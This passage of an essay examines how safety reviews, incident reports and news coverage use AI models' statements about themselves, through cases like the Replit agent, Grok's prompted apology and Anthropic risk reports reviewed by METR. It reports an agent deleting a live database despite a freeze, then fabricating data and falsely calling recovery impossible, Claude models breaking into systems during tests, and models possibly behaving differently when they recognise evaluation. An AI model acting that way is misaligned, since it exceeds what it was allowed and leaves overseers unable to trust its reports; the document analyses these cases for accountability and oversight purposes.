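These methods take very different amounts of time and money. At ten minutes each, auditing 1,518 transcripts would take about 250 hours. MASK takes less work for anyone who can use the existing items and software. *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models* was one person's project for a five-week course. Each item needs up to six answers from the model, and a judge model has to read each answer. Palta and colleagues paid about $1,000 for 3,000 human ratings of overall impressions, or roughly 33 cents each.

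The order changes when someone has to judge a particular report. A good MASK score is only weak evidence that an agent ran the tests last night, so the engineer with Example B should start by grading the claims in it.

An evaluator has far fewer options for scoring Example A. Counting instances of conduct would not settle whether Claude's answer is honest, and Ren and colleagues exclude widely debated questions from MASK because nobody can supply the right answer. She can still ask readers how honest the answer seems and adjust for style, but she should label the result as perceived honesty.

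## Using model statements in safety reviews, incident reports and the press

Most people who read an AI system's statements about itself never see the logs behind them. They read the statements in a developer's safety document, an incident report or a news story, where someone else has chosen which words to quote and how much to say about where they came from.

### What safety reviews do with a model's own words

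Anthropic's system cards report interviews in which a model answers questions about its situation. The company mostly treats the answers as facts about what the model tends to say, as when it traced Claude Mythos Preview's stock doubts to training documents. This approach is about right, because the interviews can reveal an unintended habit or a change between versions, but they can't show whether the model's account of its inner states is correct.

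Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) also includes Claude's review of the company's assessment of the risk from misalignment, meaning models acting on aims their developers did not intend. The review comes after the overall assessment and outside the eight numbered claims of the argument, so the conclusion does not formally depend on Claude's opinion.

A model's approval of a reassuring safety report shouldn't reassure reviewers. A well-behaved model might approve because it found the argument convincing, but a model with something to hide would approve too. A specific criticism is more useful because staff can check the passage it refers to, whatever the model's motives. Even then, a model could point out small faults and leave out a large one.

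Models may also answer differently when they recognise a test. Anthropic lists this among the report's limitations, and METR (2026) had raised the same worry in March about the company's assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. Reviewers sometimes hope to avoid this problem by reading a model's written reasoning, which seems less guarded than its answers. But a model may learn to write reasoning that graders like if that reasoning affects its grade, and Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company disclosed exposing this reasoning to grading pressure.

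### METR's verdict on the risk report

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the company's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low. Their best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

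METR's reason for the low rating is the models' limited capabilities, not their good character, so a model's eloquent account of its values gives no reason to lower the rating further. The reassurance from limited capabilities is also temporary. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

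The two reviews used different evidence. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report, while METR also had extensive non-public data for the November review. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review by Jurkovic and colleagues but made no redactions. Anyone who quotes a reviewer's "low" should also say what the reviewer could see.

Anthropic has already changed a risk rating because of how its models behaved. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that the company raised its estimate of the risk that models would tamper with an organisation's systems or decisions from "very low" in February to "low" in August, and attributed the change to cybersecurity incidents involving its models.

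Anthropic's February risk report relied partly on an internal survey about how staff used its models. In its review, METR (2026) objected to the survey's small sample, framing and coarse questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a negative one. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but based that conclusion on other evidence. An interview with a model deserves at least as much scrutiny, including a separate count of the times the model gave no answer.

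### The Replit confession

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, an investor in software companies, was building an app with an AI agent from Replit, a platform where people create software by describing what they want. Although he had ordered a freeze on changes, the agent deleted his live database of executive contacts. According to SFist (2025), Lemkin said the agent then fabricated reports and user data and claimed that recovery was impossible.

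Tom's Hardware quotes the agent as admitting, "when pushed", that it had made a "catastrophic error in judgment", had "panicked" and had "violated your explicit trust and instructions". A Fortune article by Nolan (2025), *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database*, quoted the agent's phrase "catastrophic failure on my part" in its headline. Readers can't tell from "when pushed" what Lemkin typed. An angry accusation might draw more remorse from an agent than a neutral request for a list of commands.

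The agent did delete the data despite an instruction not to make changes, but it was wrong about whether the data could be recovered. Lemkin seemed to believe the agent when it ruled out a rollback, but The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide described one that could undo database changes. The blogger Jack Vanlightly writes that Lemkin ran the rollback against the agent's advice and got his data back. But an article quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* credits Replit with the recovery and calls the episode "not a catastrophic software failure".

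So in the same episode the agent made a frank-sounding confession and was wrong about what Lemkin most needed to know. It also told him it had "destroyed all production data", which made the damage sound permanent. Readers watching for excuses may not think to check whether a confession exaggerates the harm.

No log could show that the agent "panicked", a word it could have picked up from programmers' accounts of similar accidents.

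### The Grok apology

In late December 2025, users of the social network X flooded Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, with requests to sexualise photographs of women and children. According to The London Economic's dates, Grok posted a note on 1 January 2026 that began, "I deeply regret an incident on Dec 28, 2025". The note described generating an image of two young girls in sexualised attire as "a failure in safeguards" and said xAI was "reviewing to prevent future issues".

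*No, Grok can't really "apologize" for posting non-consensual sexual images* reports that a user had asked Grok to "write a heartfelt apology note that explains what happened to anyone lacking ...". When someone asked instead for "a defiant non-apology", Grok dismissed the complaint with "big deal" and signed the statement "Unapologetically, Grok". Because Grok's tone followed the request each time, the apology is not evidence of an attitude Grok already held.

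Most of the outlets that covered the apology left out the prompt, according to Techdirt's *Journalistic Malpractice* (2026), so many readers learned only about the regret. *Grok Can't Apologize. Grok Isn't Sentient* cites a Newsweek headline that described Grok as apologising and a CNBC report that Grok said it was "urgently fixing" the problem. IBTimes UK's *Grok Issues Apologies After Generating Sexualised Images of Minors* called the note a "formal apology" and dated it to 28 December, the day of the incident, though the post it reproduced was dated 1 January. Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026) did explain that a user had requested the apology and that xAI had not posted it, but its opening sentence still described Grok as "admitting" what it had done.

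The apology mentioned one image, but the New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok had publicly shared at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, 2026). The OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026) puts the total at about three million between 29 December and 9 January, including 23,000 that probably depicted minors. The OECD labels that summary as AI-generated, so a reporter should trace the figures to their source before using them.

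Several days after the apology, the magazine WIRED counted at least 90 images of women in swimsuits or various states of undress in under five minutes, according to Techdirt. xAI might still have been conducting the promised review of its safeguards in private, but Grok's sentence was not evidence of that because nobody at the company had confirmed it.

### Who is left to answer

When a product does harm, news stories normally include the company's reply or say that it declined to comment. A chatbot's apology can take the place of either. *Grok Can't Apologize. Grok Isn't Sentient* complains that neither Musk nor xAI's leadership had offered an explanation, yet the headlines gave the impression that someone was taking responsibility.

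Regulators avoided this mistake by addressing the company rather than Grok. Fortune (2026) reported that Malaysia's communications regulator planned to summon a company representative and that India had set the company a 72-hour deadline. However sorry Grok sounded, it could not change a product, pay a fine or answer questions under oath, as a company can.

A reader caught up in the Replit agent's account of panicking may not ask why an agent told to change nothing could still delete live data. In *Confession Is Not a Bug Fix*, Brinsa makes the general point with a chatbot that gives a customer the wrong refund policy and then apologizes in moving detail. Brinsa suggests that the customer would probably be satisfied with a correction.

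The opposite mistake is to blame only the company's set-up and ignore the model's behaviour. In 2026, Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests, after a misconfiguration connected them to the internet. Anthropic told Congress in a letter that the incidents were best understood as a result of the misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals. Critics objected, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays their criticism and notes that the company later walked the letter back. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) identifies both a failure of operational security and two problems with the models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

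### Starting from the records

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes an investigation based on transcripts. The company first searched about 141,000 of them and found three incidents. It later found a fourth in a set of transcripts that the search had missed. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. This wider scan found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

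That is far better than asking the models what they had done, but it still relies on Claude's judgement of transcripts from Claude models. Finding the four known incidents again is a weak test of the scan. A scan that caught only half of such incidents would find all four about one time in 16, and the company may have designed this scan with those incidents in mind. A stronger test would be to plant several dozen disguised incidents among the transcripts and have people read a random sample of the transcripts Claude cleared.

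### What a confession is good for

A language model's confession can give investigators claims to check. The Replit agent's admission described an event that Lemkin could verify, and Grok's note identified an image and a date. An investigator can treat a confession like an anonymous tip, which may start an inquiry but should not appear in the findings until someone has confirmed it. Techdirt argues that a language model cannot apologise or confess at all. That may be right about apology, which requires somebody to be sorry, but it is too strong if it means that nobody can learn anything from the text.

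After an accident, the most useful questions are which command the agent ran, when, on what files, and what the system returned. Asking the agent why it did it is less useful. In an Anthropic experiment that Brinsa describes, researchers forced the out-of-place word "bread" into one of Claude's answers. When they asked about it, Claude typically apologised and called the word an accident. They then planted the concept of bread in the model's earlier internal activity and asked again. This time Claude called the word intentional and explained it with a short story it supposedly had in mind.

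Brinsa takes this as a confident account of a motive that Claude never had. It is also evidence that Claude's answer depended partly on its internal activity, since altering that activity changed the answer. On either reading, an investigator could not accept "I panicked" as the cause of a deletion, because the model may be inventing a reason that fits, and the same researchers found that their best model noticed a planted concept only about 20% of the time.

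An investigator should save the agent's confession, and the conversation that led to it, before asking anything else. Once someone has accused the agent of lying or asked it to reflect on its betrayal, it may repeat those words in later answers.

### Should developers make models speak more plainly?

Developers could reduce these problems by training models to report errors without expressing remorse, using metaphors or making claims about motive. "I deleted the database at 14:02. I have not tried to restore it" would have been more useful to Lemkin than a confession of panic. Such reports would also contain fewer claims that nobody can check.

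Brinsa also argues that people may come to think a model deserves protection, and slide from there into thinking it deserves to be believed. Proof that a model could suffer would not show that its tax advice was right, but a user who thinks of the chatbot as a being with a moral point of view may feel rude checking that advice. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar complaint in October 2026 about people who "ascribe religious force or a surrender of human judgment to AI models". He seemed to have Anthropic, a competitor, in mind, but that doesn't make the complaint wrong.

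If a developer trains a model never to mention anything like distress, its silence is no longer evidence that it has nothing to report. Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, has said that its researchers keep finding internal states that functionally resemble joy, fear and grief, but that he doesn't know what this means. Researchers who want to find out may need to compare those states with what the model reports, and a trained denial would spoil the comparison. Kim and Street's experiments on small models suggest that training a model to give one kind of answer can also affect other kinds.

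Developers could avoid much of this conflict by separating rules about wording from rules about content. Banning "I am profoundly sorry" changes how a report is worded, whereas requiring "I have no feelings" adds a claim. A developer could require plain error reports in its products while letting researchers question versions of the model that it had not trained to claim or deny feelings. It would also have to disclose which version the researchers questioned.

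On 8 October 2026, Anthropic announced a ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its models, to apply only in extreme cases. Business Standard's *Can AI 'feel' pain?* (2026) reports that the company is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status, while Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, says AI systems are not conscious and do not suffer. In TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings* (2026), Suleyman calls protecting model welfare "very dangerous", arguing that models that learn in training that their welfare matters will be very hard to control.

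Anthropic can reply that, as Brinsa notes, its constitution ranks human oversight as Claude's top priority for now. But a written priority doesn't settle whether a trained model will follow it in a conflict. Researchers could test Suleyman's prediction by training copies of one model on documents that differ only in their statements about its welfare, then comparing how often each copy resists correction or shutdown. This could show whether the language makes models harder to control, but not whether their welfare matters. If it does matter, a developer would have a reason to look for safer ways of talking about it before dropping the subject.

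### A format for reporting a model's words

A reporter or safety reviewer can prevent most of the errors in these cases by giving five things in a fixed order.

1. **The full prompt**, with any earlier messages that could have shaped the answer. Readers who saw the request for a "heartfelt apology note" would have known what they were reading.
2. **The number of samples**, meaning how many answers the questioner drew, how they chose the one they quote, and how often the model gave no clear answer.
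3. **The claims, restated plainly**, including those a reasonable reader would assume.
4. **The result of checking each claim**, next to the claim itself. A reader who meets the claim first and the correction a page later may remember only the claim.
5. **The original wording**, last, so that readers know what the evidence supports before they meet the phrasing.

A reporter who doesn't have room for all of this can still write a sentence such as "A user asked Grok for a heartfelt apology, and it generated one; xAI has not commented." Readers then learn about the prompt before the apology, and they know which company should respond.

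Here is the format filled in for the polished report in Example B, with invented details. The engineer has kept the agent's original report and has asked for it again nine times from the same point in the job to see how much the wording varies.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Full prompt | "Run every test in the project and tell me the result." The agent had no other instructions about how to report. |
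| Samples | Ten: the original, quoted below, and nine repeats. All ten gave the same test results. Four, including the original, expressed a preference for plain speaking. |
| Claim 1 | The agent ran all the tests. **Confirmed:** the machine's own log shows that all 214 tests ran. |
| Claim 2 | Two tests failed. **Confirmed:** the log shows two failures, both in the payment code. |
| Implied claim | The agent did not remove or change any tests first. **Confirmed:** the project's change history shows no edits to the test files. |
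| Claim 3 | The agent prefers accurate reports to pleasing ones. **Not checked:** this would require jobs in which the user hopes for a clean result. |
| Original wording | "I would rather tell you this plainly than let a green tick flatter us both: I ran all the tests, and two failed." |

The engineer's manager can act on the first three claims and send someone to fix the payment code. The fourth claim stays in the report, marked as unchecked so that readers don't mistake it for a finding about the agent's honesty.
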